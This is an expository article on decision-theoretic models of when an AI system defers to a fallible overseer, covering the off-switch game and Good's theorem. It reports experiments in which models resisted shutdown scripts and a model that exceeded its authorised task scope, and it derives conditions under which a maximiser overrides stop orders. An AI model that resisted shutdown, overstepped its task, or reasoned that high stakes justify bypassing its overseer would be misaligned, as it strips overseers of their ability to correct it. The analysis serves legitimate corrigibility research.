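# Formal models of caution toward a fallible overseer, and when an AI system should defer

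## The problem of an overseer who is almost always right

An AI system's overseer is the person or body entitled to instruct, correct or stop it. The system defers when it lets the overseer's decision settle what happens, even if that decision is to stop the system. Formal models of deference use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to work out when a system would defer and which beliefs or goals would lead it to do so. These models must account for the fact that even a very good overseer occasionally gives a wrong order.

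Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, list deference to humans among twenty-nine research directions that might lower the risk of human extinction. A deferential system, in their sense, actively leaves certain decisions to people, possibly even when it believes it understands the matter better. They compare this to a doctor who is confident that a patient needs an anaesthetic to sleep and expects him to refuse it, but must by law ask him rather than slip it in with his other medicines. They also describe how too much deference could cause harm. If a powerful system ran a city's electrical grid and let one person shut it down, many people might suffer or die.

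Designers cannot yet take deference for granted, although the evidence is patchy. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A user instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence for predictions of catastrophe, and he seems right, because nothing in the task did any harm and much of the resistance may have come from muddled instructions.

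A related worry arose in late September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in those tests the model tended to exceed the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing hard tasks, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles.

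### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theory describes a choice in terms of states, acts and outcomes. A state is one way the facts may be, outside the chooser's control. An act is something the chooser can do, and it leads to an outcome in each state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The states are rain and no rain, the acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it, and the outcomes are being dry but encumbered, wet, or dry with free hands.

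A utility is a number that measures how much the chooser prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might bring, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(act) = Σ p(state) × u(outcome of the act in that state)

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for staying dry with an umbrella, 0 for getting wet and 10 for staying dry without one. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. With utilities of 4, 2 and 8, the ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4, so the maximiser leaves it.

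*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) applies the same framework to a retailer's AI customer-service agent. The states include whether the product is defective and whether the customer is lying. The acts are to refund at once, to refuse an immediate refund, and to have the product shipped back for assessment.

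What follows relies mostly on two more ideas, weak dominance and admissibility. One act weakly dominates another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A sound umbrella weakly dominates a leaky one of the same weight, because the two are equally good on a dry day and the sound one is better in the rain. Admissibility is the requirement never to choose an act that another available act weakly dominates. Maximizing expected utility does not guarantee admissibility, even though the requirement seems obvious.

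The reason is that the chooser ignores some events (sets of states). An event is Savage-null, after the statistician Leonard Savage, when changing what the acts bring about in it never changes the agent's preferences between them. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) explains that, for an expected-utility maximiser, the Savage-null events are exactly those with probability zero. A walker who gives rain probability zero is therefore indifferent between the sound umbrella and the leaky one, and may take the leaky one without breaking any rule of the theory.

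### A stop order

Suppose an overseer orders a system to stop in the middle of a long task. The order is genuine, and it is either right or an honest mistake, perhaps because the overseer misread a report. The system has no time to ask. It can stop and save the unfinished work, stop and discard it, or carry on.

| Act | The order is right | The order is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and save the work | 10 | 6 |
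| Stop and discard the work | 10 | 0 |
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The utilities are invented, but each has a rationale. If the order is right, nobody will want the work again, so saving it adds nothing. If the order is a mistake, the overseer can restart from the saved work and recover a little of what the stop lost. The million represents an extremely important task, such as keeping a city's power on.

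If p is the probability that the order is a mistake, saving has an expected utility of 10 − 4p, discarding has 10 − 10p, and carrying on has 1,000,000p.

A designer who wanted the system to trust its overseer completely might set p to zero. Both ways of stopping then score 10 and carrying on scores 0, so the system correctly stops. But it is indifferent between saving the work and discarding it, even though saving weakly dominates discarding. Its choice between them is arbitrary and may depend on the order in which the program lists its options. Blume and colleagues trace this fault to the ordinary theory, in which all acts rank equally once we condition on an event that the agent gives probability zero.

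The harm goes beyond one lost file. Backups, activity logs and leaving a machine in a state where someone can restart it may be worth having only if the overseer turns out to be wrong. A system with p at zero assigns them no value for that reason. It also can't learn that the overseer is wrong, because by Bayes' theorem a hypothesis that starts at probability zero stays there whatever the evidence. The statistician Dennis Lindley warned against giving probability zero to anything short of a logical falsehood. He named this rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

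In this example, the designer could keep p at zero and add admissibility as a tie-breaker, because saving beats discarding in the only state where they differ. This stops working when the overseer can be wrong in more than one way. Suppose the overseer may have misread the report or confused two systems, and that one way of stopping has utilities of 10, 6 and 0 across the three states (right, misread, confused), while another has 10, 0 and 5. Neither dominates the other. To choose between them, the system needs some estimate of which mistake is more likely, and it has none if it assigns both a probability of zero.

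So let p be positive. If the order is right, stopping is better than carrying on by 10. If the order is a mistake, carrying on is better than stopping and saving by 999,994. Carrying on comes out ahead once

p > 10 / 1,000,004,

which is about one in 100,000. An overseer who gave one mistaken stop order in fifty thousand would be a marvel of reliability, and a system facing these payoffs would override every order that overseer gave. When no state has probability zero, as Blume and colleagues observe, the decision maker must trade gains in any one state against gains in any other. Benavoli and colleagues draw the consequence for shutdown: if getting round a stop instruction has the higher utility, then a maximiser is not merely free to do it, but rationally required to.

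In a narrow band between zero and that threshold, ordinary expected utility gives the answer most people would want. At p = one in a million, saving scores 9.999996, discarding 9.99999 and carrying on 1, so the system stops and saves its work. But the band narrows as the stakes rise. If carrying on after a mistaken order is worth M, the threshold is 10 / (M + 4), so an M of a billion puts it at about one in a hundred million. A system that overrates the importance of its task by a factor of a hundred needs only about a hundredth as much doubt before it disobeys. A cap on utilities would keep the band fixed, but the designer would have to know the cap and keep p below the threshold it implies. The designer would then be choosing p for its effect on behaviour rather than estimating how often overseers err.

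There is a reasonable case for carrying on. If the chance that the overseer is mistaken really is one in a thousand, and the work really is worth a million, then disobeying has an expected utility of 1,000, against just under 10 for obeying. Thorstad states the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different ones. The case for deferring has to rest either on distrust of the system's numbers or on the view that the decision belongs to someone else whatever the numbers are, as with the doctor and her patient. A designer could try to represent the distrust by adding states in which the system has miscalculated, but those states would need probabilities and payoffs too, and a large enough payoff in another state could still outweigh them.

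### Almost certain, and certain at the first level

One meaning of "the system is sure that the overseer is right" is that the system gives this a probability of 0.999. That is near-certainty in the everyday sense, but in the stop-order case it is far from enough to make the system obey, because p, the probability that the overseer is wrong, is still a hundred times the threshold. A higher probability is enough only up to some level of stakes. At 0.999999, the system obeys when carrying on after a mistaken order is worth a million, but disobeys when it is worth ten million.

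The phrase can also mean that the system first compares its acts assuming the order is right, and considers a possible mistake only to break ties. The system is then certain at the first level that the order is right, but it hasn't ruled out a mistake. In the example, if the order is right, carrying on scores 0 and both ways of stopping score 10, so the system rejects carrying on, whatever it would score if the order were mistaken. To choose between the two ways of stopping, the system compares their scores if the order is mistaken. The one that saves the work scores 6 and the other scores 0, so the system saves the work.

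Blume and colleagues formalize this idea as a lexicographic probability system, an ordered list of probability distributions in which a later one counts only when all the earlier ones leave two acts tied. For example, a thrown die is infinitely more likely to land on a face than on an edge, and infinitely more likely to land on an edge than on a corner, but none of these outcomes need be impossible. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* offers a way to read some of these lists as a series of hypotheses, each with probability zero according to those before it. The first hypothesis would be that the overseer is right, and the second that the overseer has made a mistake.

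In this small example, a system can be practically certain that its overseer is right and still rank its responses to the overseer's errors. Whether it should be that certain is much less clear, because the feature that blocks a spurious million also blocks a real one. If the order to shut down the city's grid really is a mistake, such a system still stops and saves its work.

That drawback would be harder to justify if an ordinary expected-utility maximiser could come to defer because deferring raised its expected utility. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found conditions under which it does. They used the off-switch game, a model in which a machine chooses between acting, switching itself off, and letting a human decide.

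## When an expected-utility maximiser lets the overseer decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine and its overseer. The machine is considering an act whose utility to the overseer is U. The overseer knows U. The machine wants U to be as large as possible but has only a probability distribution over its value, since people can rarely write down everything they want from a complicated system. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the overseer, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields zero. Or it can defer by telling the overseer what it intends to do and waiting, and she then either lets the act go ahead, for U, or switches the machine off, for zero.

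The machine's only aim here is to maximise the overseer's utility, so it has no inherent reason to avoid being switched off. It will bypass her only if it expects her decision to make things worse by her own standards.

### A perfect overseer

Suppose the overseer never errs, so she allows the act when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Deferring then yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero, and its expected utility is E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the machine's beliefs. Acting at once has expected utility E[U] and switching off has expected utility zero, so the best the machine can do without the overseer is max(E[U], 0).

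Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as zero. Averaging preserves both inequalities, so E[max(U, 0)] is at least E[U] and at least zero. Hence

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

and the machine never loses by deferring to a perfect overseer.

An expected-utility maximiser usually gains by letting the overseer decide. Deferring beats acting at once by the average harm the overseer would prevent, and beats switching off by the average benefit she would let through. The gain over the better alternative is the smaller of these two amounts. If the machine assigns probability 0.6 to U = +10 and 0.4 to U = −10, acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and deferring is worth 6, so the gain is 4.

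The gain disappears when the machine is certain of U. If it knows that U is +10, deferring and acting at once are both worth 10, because the overseer would approve the act. If it knows that U is −10, deferring is worth the same as switching off. Certainty about the sign of U is enough for a tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem of decision theory on which free information never lowers expected utility. The overseer's decision gives the machine information about whether the act is good, which adds nothing if the machine already knows.

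All this depends on her decision being related to U. If she pressed the switch at random and let the act go ahead with probability r, deferring would be worth r × E[U]. This value lies between zero and E[U], so it can never exceed the larger of the two. The machine would therefore have no reason to let her decide.

### An overseer who errs at a fixed rate

Real overseers fall somewhere between perfection and lightning. Suppose that the act is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability q, whichever it is. Deferring brings +10 when the act is good and she approves it, and −10 when it is bad and she approves it by mistake:

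10p(1 − q) − 10(1 − p)q = 10p − 10q.

Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. Deferring is at least as good as switching off when q is at most p, and at least as good as acting when q is at most 1 − p. So the machine defers only if q is at most the smaller of p and 1 − p.

| Probability that the act is good | Worth of acting at once | Worth of deferring to an overseer who errs 10% of the time | Highest error rate at which the machine defers |
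|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

The smaller of p and 1 − p is also the rate at which the machine would be wrong if it followed its own best guess. With equal stakes, the machine therefore defers to an overseer who errs no more often than it would. A machine that is 60% sure will defer to an overseer who is wrong up to 40% of the time. One that is 99% sure will bypass an overseer who is wrong 2% of the time, and few people judging unfamiliar plans are wrong less often than that.

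The value of q is also unlikely to stay fixed as machines take on longer tasks. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers an overseer who wrongly orders a shutdown 10% of the time and argues that such mistakes should become more common as plans grow longer and more complex. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework in which a machine learns what a person wants by watching and interacting with her.) A machine could ask about one small step at a time, but the essay points out that an assistant that sought approval before picking up each mug would be nearly useless. If each question takes the overseer some effort to answer, the machine will skip the ones whose answers it can nearly predict.

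The stakes need not be equal. Let a good act bring a gain of G and a bad one a loss of L. Deferring is worth p(1 − q)G − (1 − p)qL and acting at once is worth pG − (1 − p)L, so deferring is at least as good as acting when

(1 − p)L(1 − q) ≥ pGq.

The left side is the expected harm that the overseer rightly prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that she wrongly blocks. The matching condition for deferring to be at least as good as switching off is

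pG(1 − q) ≥ (1 − p)Lq,

which compares the benefit she rightly lets through with the harm she lets through by mistake. Both conditions hold when q is no greater than the smaller of pG and (1 − p)L, divided by their sum.

Large losses therefore make the machine much more tolerant of the overseer's errors. If it is 99% sure that the act is good, and a good act gains 10 while a bad one loses 990, then pG and (1 − p)L are both 9.9, and the machine will defer to anyone who errs at most half the time. Large gains have the opposite effect. If the act is equally likely to be good or bad, and the gain is 1,000,000 and the loss 10, the machine bypasses any overseer who errs more than about once in 100,000 decisions.

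That is practically the threshold at which the system in the stop-order example began to disobey, because deferring and obeying depend on the same condition. Suppose the machine could hear the overseer say "off" and then choose whether to comply. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the act is good rather than bad would now be pq to (1 − p)(1 − q), so complying would be at least as good as carrying on exactly when (1 − p)(1 − q)L ≥ pqG. This is also the condition for deferring rather than acting in the first place. Whenever the machine is willing to ask, it is therefore willing to obey the answer, so it doesn't need to be bound in advance to comply.

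### Mistakes that become rarer as more is at stake

A fixed error rate makes the overseer as likely to blunder over a catastrophe as over a trifle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which she lets the act go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how noisy her choices are. When β is zero she makes no mistakes, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin toss. With β at 5, she approves an act worth 1 about 55% of the time, an act worth 10 about 88% of the time, and an act worth 50 almost always.

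They also assume that the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². They then prove that the gain from deferring, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here C is the event that the overseer reverses what the machine would have done on its own best guess. If these reversals came at random, the machine would lose |μ| of utility on average from each one, and the subtracted term is that loss. The other term is the value of the information in her decision, which is the machine's uncertainty multiplied by the average of the slope π′(U). This slope is how much more likely she is to approve an act when its utility rises a little. If she switches off nearly everything, or decides almost at random, the average slope is close to zero and her decision carries little information.

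When the slope is positive and μ is zero, deferring is always the better choice. The machine has no best guess, so on average it loses nothing by being corrected. As μ moves away from zero, the machine needs either more uncertainty or a less noisy overseer before it will defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, while the toddler could hardly judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. The example is persuasive but a little uncomfortable, because the formula cannot distinguish a toddler from an adult whose judgement the machine merely rates too low.

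A designer can make a machine more willing to defer by making it more uncertain, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a designer builds a machine for customers whose tastes vary, and the machine receives a noisy signal of each customer's taste. The machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the signal warranted. With more uncertainty than that, it could no longer tell which act to propose, and the loss was steeper when it had more acts to choose from. The paper concludes that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

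*The Veto Variable* (2026) takes the same two conditions from this work and observes that the case for deference weakens if the machine's uncertainty is not well calibrated or if the overseer's interventions are not good enough evidence of what she wants.

### Five numbers

Bell-shaped beliefs and a smooth error curve simplify the algebra, but neither is a very natural assumption. A machine might think an act is almost certainly harmless but has a small chance of causing disaster, a belief that looks nothing like a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) set out to drop both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*.

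They begin by observing that someone with only two options can err only by picking the worse one, so every kind of irrationality can be described by the probability of doing so. Because game theory deals with rational players, they represent an overseer who sometimes errs as a perfectly rational player who has the overseer's own utility function with some probability and its exact negative otherwise. Chance determines whether the act is good or bad and whether the overseer is rational or, in their term, anti-rational, giving four possible games. The overseer and the machine have the same goal in the two games where she is rational and directly opposed goals in the other two.

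The machine cannot see which of the four it is in, so it averages over them. To do this, Wängberg and colleagues find, it needs only five numbers:

- the probability p that the act is good
- the average gain G if it is good
- the average loss L if it is bad
- the probability that the overseer decides correctly when the act is good
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad

Write q₁ for her error rate on good acts and q₂ for her error rate on bad ones. Deferring is worth

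p(1 − q₁)G − (1 − p)q₂L,

and the machine prefers to act at once when pq₁G > (1 − p)(1 − q₂)L. If the two error rates are equal, this reduces to the condition for a fixed q.

The value of deferring depends on each of the overseer's two error rates, not only on how often she is wrong overall. If an act is good with probability 0.9, and gains 10 if good but loses 50 if bad, acting at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4. A cautious overseer who blocks 30% of good acts and allows 5% of bad ones makes deferring worth 6.3 − 0.25 = 6.05. A lenient overseer who blocks no good acts but allows 90% of bad ones makes it worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. The machine therefore gains more by deferring to the cautious overseer, even though she is wrong in 27.5% of cases and the lenient one in only 9%.

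Wängberg and colleagues present their result as covering any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, which is slightly too broad. Multiplying an error rate by an average gain is correct only if the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake among good acts, and likewise among bad ones. Suppose that a good act is equally likely to be worth 1 or 100, and that she wrongly blocks every act worth 1 but none worth 100. The average gain is 50.5 and she is right half the time, so the formula gives 25.25, but she actually secures an average of 50. The five numbers therefore understate the value of deferring to an overseer who is more careful when more is at stake. To correct this, one can replace the share of decisions she gets right with the shares of the total benefit and total harm that she lets through.

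Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study the same kind of overseer with two machines whose payoffs depend on what both of them do. Each machine can choose one of two acts or ask the overseer to choose for it. They count the pair as deferential when both machines ask in the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither machine would gain by changing its own choice alone. They map the beliefs and overseer error rates at which this happens, so that a designer could in principle keep the machines inside the safe region. When the machines were unsure whether they were playing a game in which each had one best act regardless of what the other did, or one closer to rock-paper-scissors, they found regions where a machine grew more inclined to ask as the overseer grew less reliable, whereas with a single machine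 and a single act, more mistakes can only make deferring less attractive.

### Learning from what the overseer prefers

The 2017 model assumes that the machine already has the five numbers. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects that the machine therefore never learns what the overseer wants. It also calls it counterintuitive that an irrational person in the model minimises her own utility. People who choose badly are usually tired, hurried or unable to tell two options apart.

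The complaint about minimising is fair as a point about psychology, but it matters less to the calculation. With two options, choosing the worse one is the same as minimising utility, whatever the motive. The complaint would matter more if the overseer had three or more options, since a confused person seldom picks the very worst. The complaint about learning is more fundamental, because a machine's uncertainty about U ought to depend on its evidence.

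In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message and a player without it responds. Benavoli and colleagues build a version in which the overseer's private information is her utility function and her message is a list of comparisons between pairs of options. In their risotto example, she reports that she prefers 6.5 units of butter to 3.5, 7 to 5, and so on. The machine starts with a broad probability distribution over the possible functions from butter to taste (a Gaussian process) and narrows it by Bayes' theorem as the comparisons come in. It can learn the order of her preferences but not their true scale, because many different utility functions would produce the same comparisons.

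The machine then has a new recipe to suggest, and the overseer has the best one she already knows. The machine can make the new recipe, leave things as they are, or defer and let her pick. Her judgement of each recipe includes a random error, so she chooses almost at random between two that are nearly equally good, but reliably picks the better one when it is far better. The results fall into four cases.

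| | The overseer chooses without error | The overseer's choices are noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine is certain of her utilities** | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |
| **The machine is uncertain** | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal only if its expected utility is at least that of both alternatives |

Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deferring to an imperfect overseer, but it is not sufficient. A machine that is certain which recipe she likes better has nothing to learn from asking and might get the wrong answer. For an uncertain machine, suppose the known recipe is worth 0, the machine's estimate of the new recipe's value has a mean of 1, and the combined noise in the overseer's comparison has a standard deviation of 1. Making the new recipe at once has an expected value of 1. If the machine's estimate has a standard deviation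 of 2, deferring is worth about 1.32, so the machine defers. If the standard deviation is 1, deferring is worth about 0.98, so the machine makes the new recipe without asking, even though it still assigns a 16% chance to her liking it less.

The result depends on whether the machine has any uncertainty. A machine that is certain bypasses an imperfect overseer just as readily when it is wrong as when it is right. Benavoli and colleagues therefore advise against building machines that estimate a person's utilities as single best guesses. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the message was a set of 30 noisy comparisons. A machine that kept only its best guess never deferred, while three that kept a measure of their uncertainty deferred in some runs and behaved much like one another. The simulations follow the theorem closely, so they are better read as an illustration than as independent evidence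 about systems in use.

A machine is less likely to defer if asking lowers its utility. If it is certain of the overseer's utilities and the overseer is perfect, it is indifferent about asking when asking loses it nothing, and any loss makes it prefer not to ask. An uncertain machine asks only when the expected gain is at least as large as the loss. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that an overseer who wants to keep her off switch should not penalise the machine for consulting her.

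### When the overseer must rank what she cannot compare

So far, the noise in the overseer's choices has come from a defect in her. In the later paper that discusses the retailer's customer-service agent, Benavoli and colleagues show that the method of questioning can also create noise.

Suppose that the overseer judges replies to a customer by cost and fairness, and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. She prefers a reply that is better on both counts. If one reply is cheaper and the other fairer, she may find them incomparable, which is different from finding them equally good. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that when she is forced to pick, she chooses by weighting the two standards, and that the weighting varies from one occasion to the next because her preferences don't fix it.

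Suppose reply A is better than reply B by 4 on cost but worse by 3.5 on fairness. The overseer's weight on cost averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest of the weight goes to fairness. She picks A whenever her weight on cost exceeds 3.5/7.5, or about 0.47, which happens roughly 63% of the time, so she sometimes contradicts herself when asked the same question on different days. If A were instead better by 3.5 on fairness, she would choose it every time.

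A machine that assumes a single utility function treats these reversals as the errors of a boundedly rational person, even though she was only made to choose between options she could not compare. Benavoli and colleagues show that the pattern matches their earlier noise model, except that the amount of noise varies from pair to pair and is greatest where the two standards conflict. A machine that is certain of her utilities will therefore never defer to her. They note that the comparisons used to align AI systems are generally collected without an option to call two answers incomparable, and they call the current procedure flawed from the start.

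Their remedy is to let the overseer say that she can't rank the options, and to have the machine learn several utility functions instead of one. Deferring to a rational overseer is then never dominated, meaning that no alternative is better for her by the relevant standards. They say this recovers the original result, but the guarantee is weaker, because an undominated act need not be the best one. Where two acts are incomparable, the machine has no reason to prefer asking over going ahead. The argument against forced choices also applies in full only to a machine with no uncertainty. A machine that is unsure of the overseer's utilities may still defer to her if her answers vary only a little.

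In all of these models, any mistake about the act comes from either the overseer's error or the machine's ignorance of what she wants. If the machine can also see facts about the situation that she can't, it may have reason to bypass her even when she makes perfect use of what she knows.

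## Why uncertainty and information do not guarantee deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their off-switch result to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on free information, which seems to imply that a machine unsure of what its overseer wants will always have a reason to consult her. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that real machines may not meet the theorem's conditions, and that a machine that meets all of them may still refuse to defer.

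### Good's theorem

Suppose a machine must choose one act from a fixed set. It can choose now, or it can first learn which of several events E has occurred. If it chooses now, it gets the highest expected utility available on its present beliefs, max E[f], where f ranges over the acts. If it learns first, it picks the best act for whatever it has learned. Good's result is that

Σ p(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f].

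The proof starts with the act that has the highest expected utility now. That act remains available whatever the machine learns, and the machine will switch to another only if the other has a higher expected utility given the news. Its choice therefore has at least as high an expected utility as the original act after every piece of news, and so also on average.

Each condition of the theorem supports a step in the argument for deference.

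| Condition | What it contributes to the case for deferring |
|---|---|
| The machine maximises expected utility | It values asking at the average of what follows each answer |
| It is certain that it will update by Bayes' theorem | It expects to make good use of the answer |
| Learning is free, and changes neither the options nor the utilities | The proposed act is still available, and worth as much as before, once the overseer has answered |
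| The possible pieces of news exclude one another and cover every case | She says either "go" or "stop", and the machine can tell which |

The third condition can easily fail. For example, a proposal might change what the overseer wants, and Neth notes that a machine could then have an incentive to make her preferences easier to satisfy.

More importantly, deferring is not the same as learning. A machine that learns her answer can still ignore it. A machine that defers cannot, because "stop" removes the option of going ahead. As before, let U be the utility of the act to the overseer, with zero for switching off. Acting at once is worth

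Pr(go) × E[U | go] + Pr(stop) × E[U | stop],

and deferring is worth only Pr(go) × E[U | go]. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting when E[U | stop] ≤ 0, and at least as good as switching off when E[U | go] ≥ 0. In words, her "stop" must be bad enough news to make the act not worth doing, and her "go" must be good enough news to make it worth doing. Good's theorem guarantees neither.

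### Total trust

Both inequalities hold if the machine trusts the overseer in a sense that comes from the philosophy of expertise. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) study modest experts, who are not certain that they deserve deference. Under the most popular principle, Reflection, you adopt an expert's probabilities once you learn them, but this leads to inconsistency when the expert is modest. A weaker principle, New Reflection, avoids the inconsistency but lets you defer to someone you regard as an anti-expert. Dorst and colleagues propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with her opinions rather than your own.

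Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give the matching condition on beliefs, called total trust. With the machine in the role of the one who trusts, it is

E_machine[X | E_overseer[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

for every quantity X and every number t. If the machine learns that the overseer's estimate of something is at least t, its own estimate becomes at least t too. Dorst and colleagues proved that, when the two share the same payoffs, total trust is equivalent to being willing to let the other decide in every possible decision problem. It is also equivalent to always expecting her estimates to be more accurate than one's own. Setting X to U and t to zero gives the inequality for "go", and setting X to −U gives the one for "stop".

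A machine can have total trust in its overseer without copying her opinions. One of Herrmann and colleagues' examples has two equally likely states, say that pump A is faulty or that pump B is. If it is A, the overseer gives A a probability of 0.8. If it is B, she gives B a probability of 0.9. Repairing the right pump is worth 1 and repairing the wrong one −1. A machine that chose for itself would expect 0, and one that let her choose would expect 1, because she gives the faulty pump the higher probability in both states. But if she told the machine that her probability for A was 0.8, it would be certain that A was faulty, because she reports that number only when A is faulty.

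This condition is still very demanding because it covers every decision the two might face. If their values differ as well, Herrmann and colleagues show that the machine would have to agree with her ranking of acts once it knew her beliefs and values. They are writing about people who delegate to AI systems, but the same mathematics applies when a machine defers to a person. They also find that trust over a narrow range of decisions can survive much more disagreement. An off switch needs the two inequalities to hold only for the plan at hand, so a machine may defer on one plan and bypass the overseer on the next without being inconsistent.

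### Machines that would rather not know

Some theories of choice give extra weight to bad outcomes, and a machine that uses one may decline free information. Neth's main example is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. An option's value is the utility of its worst possible outcome plus each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious machine might use the square of that probability.

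Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the overseer errs 20% of the time. For an expected-utility maximiser, deferring is worth 3, so it asks. For the cautious machine, deferring has a worst outcome of −10, a 90% chance of at least zero and a 40% chance of +10, which makes it worth

−10 + 0.9² × 10 + 0.4² × 10 = −0.3.

Switching off is worth zero, so the machine switches off without asking. If it had heard her say "go", it would have been 80% sure that the act was good, valued acting at −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8, and gone ahead. It avoids her answer because it predicts how it would respond and, before hearing it, judges the chance of being misled to be too high.

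The refusal does no harm here because the cautious option is to stop. If carrying on were safe and stopping were risky, as might be true for a system that keeps a city's power on, the same calculation would lead the machine to carry on without asking. Neth adds that machines with imprecise probabilities, which represent a probability as a range of values instead of a single number, can also turn down free information. Designers could choose not to build any of these machines, but many people are sensitive to risk themselves, as Neth points out, and they might want a machine that acts for them to be so too.

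An ordinary maximiser can also have reason to avoid information if it doubts its ability to update correctly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine will at best approximate it, and an advanced one will probably know this. Neth borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant, Rob, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. In one version, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking her first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is reliable and Rob uses it properly. If Rob instead has a chance δ of garbling the update and doing the reverse of what she said, the expected value of asking is 40.5 − 41δ, which falls below 40 once δ exceeds about 1.2%.

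### Misleading answers

Neth gets the same 1.2% threshold when the error is in Alice's answer and Rob's updating is perfect. This threshold is familiar for a fallible overseer, but the comparison with learning is new. If her answer is misleading 2% of the time, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. After a "no", Rob would think it 84% likely that she didn't want the hotel. He would still expect the booking to be worth about 2.8, because she gains 45 on average if she likes it and loses only 5 if she doesn't. Rob meets every condition of Good's theorem and is willing to hear Alice's answer before choosing, but he would not defer to her.

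Alice's answers can mislead the machine for reasons that are hard to remove. The machine may mishear her, or she may be lying, deceiving herself or bargaining. Neth doubts that designers could simply build in the belief that people never mislead, because an assistant needs an accurate picture of human psychology to do many tasks well, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

As long as answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior, the beliefs it starts with. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify exactly what people want, but Neth suspects that specifying the right prior over what people want is equally hard. He also describes a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI systems are safe, because the strong assumptions that allow interesting proofs may not hold for real systems, while weaker assumptions that hold more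 widely prove little. He argues that people mislead too often for refusals to defer to be extremely rare in practice. That is plausible, but his examples do not show how common refusals would be, and a machine with a sensible prior would refuse mainly where it was right to.

### When each side sees different things

Even a perfectly rational overseer can give the wrong order if she lacks facts that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original game's moves and its assumption that both sides want the same thing, but lets each side see only part of the situation.

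In the leading example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has code that works on one version or the other, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoffs for running the code are shown below, and the payoff for not running it is zero.

| | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
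|---|---|---|
| **She has version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **She has version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

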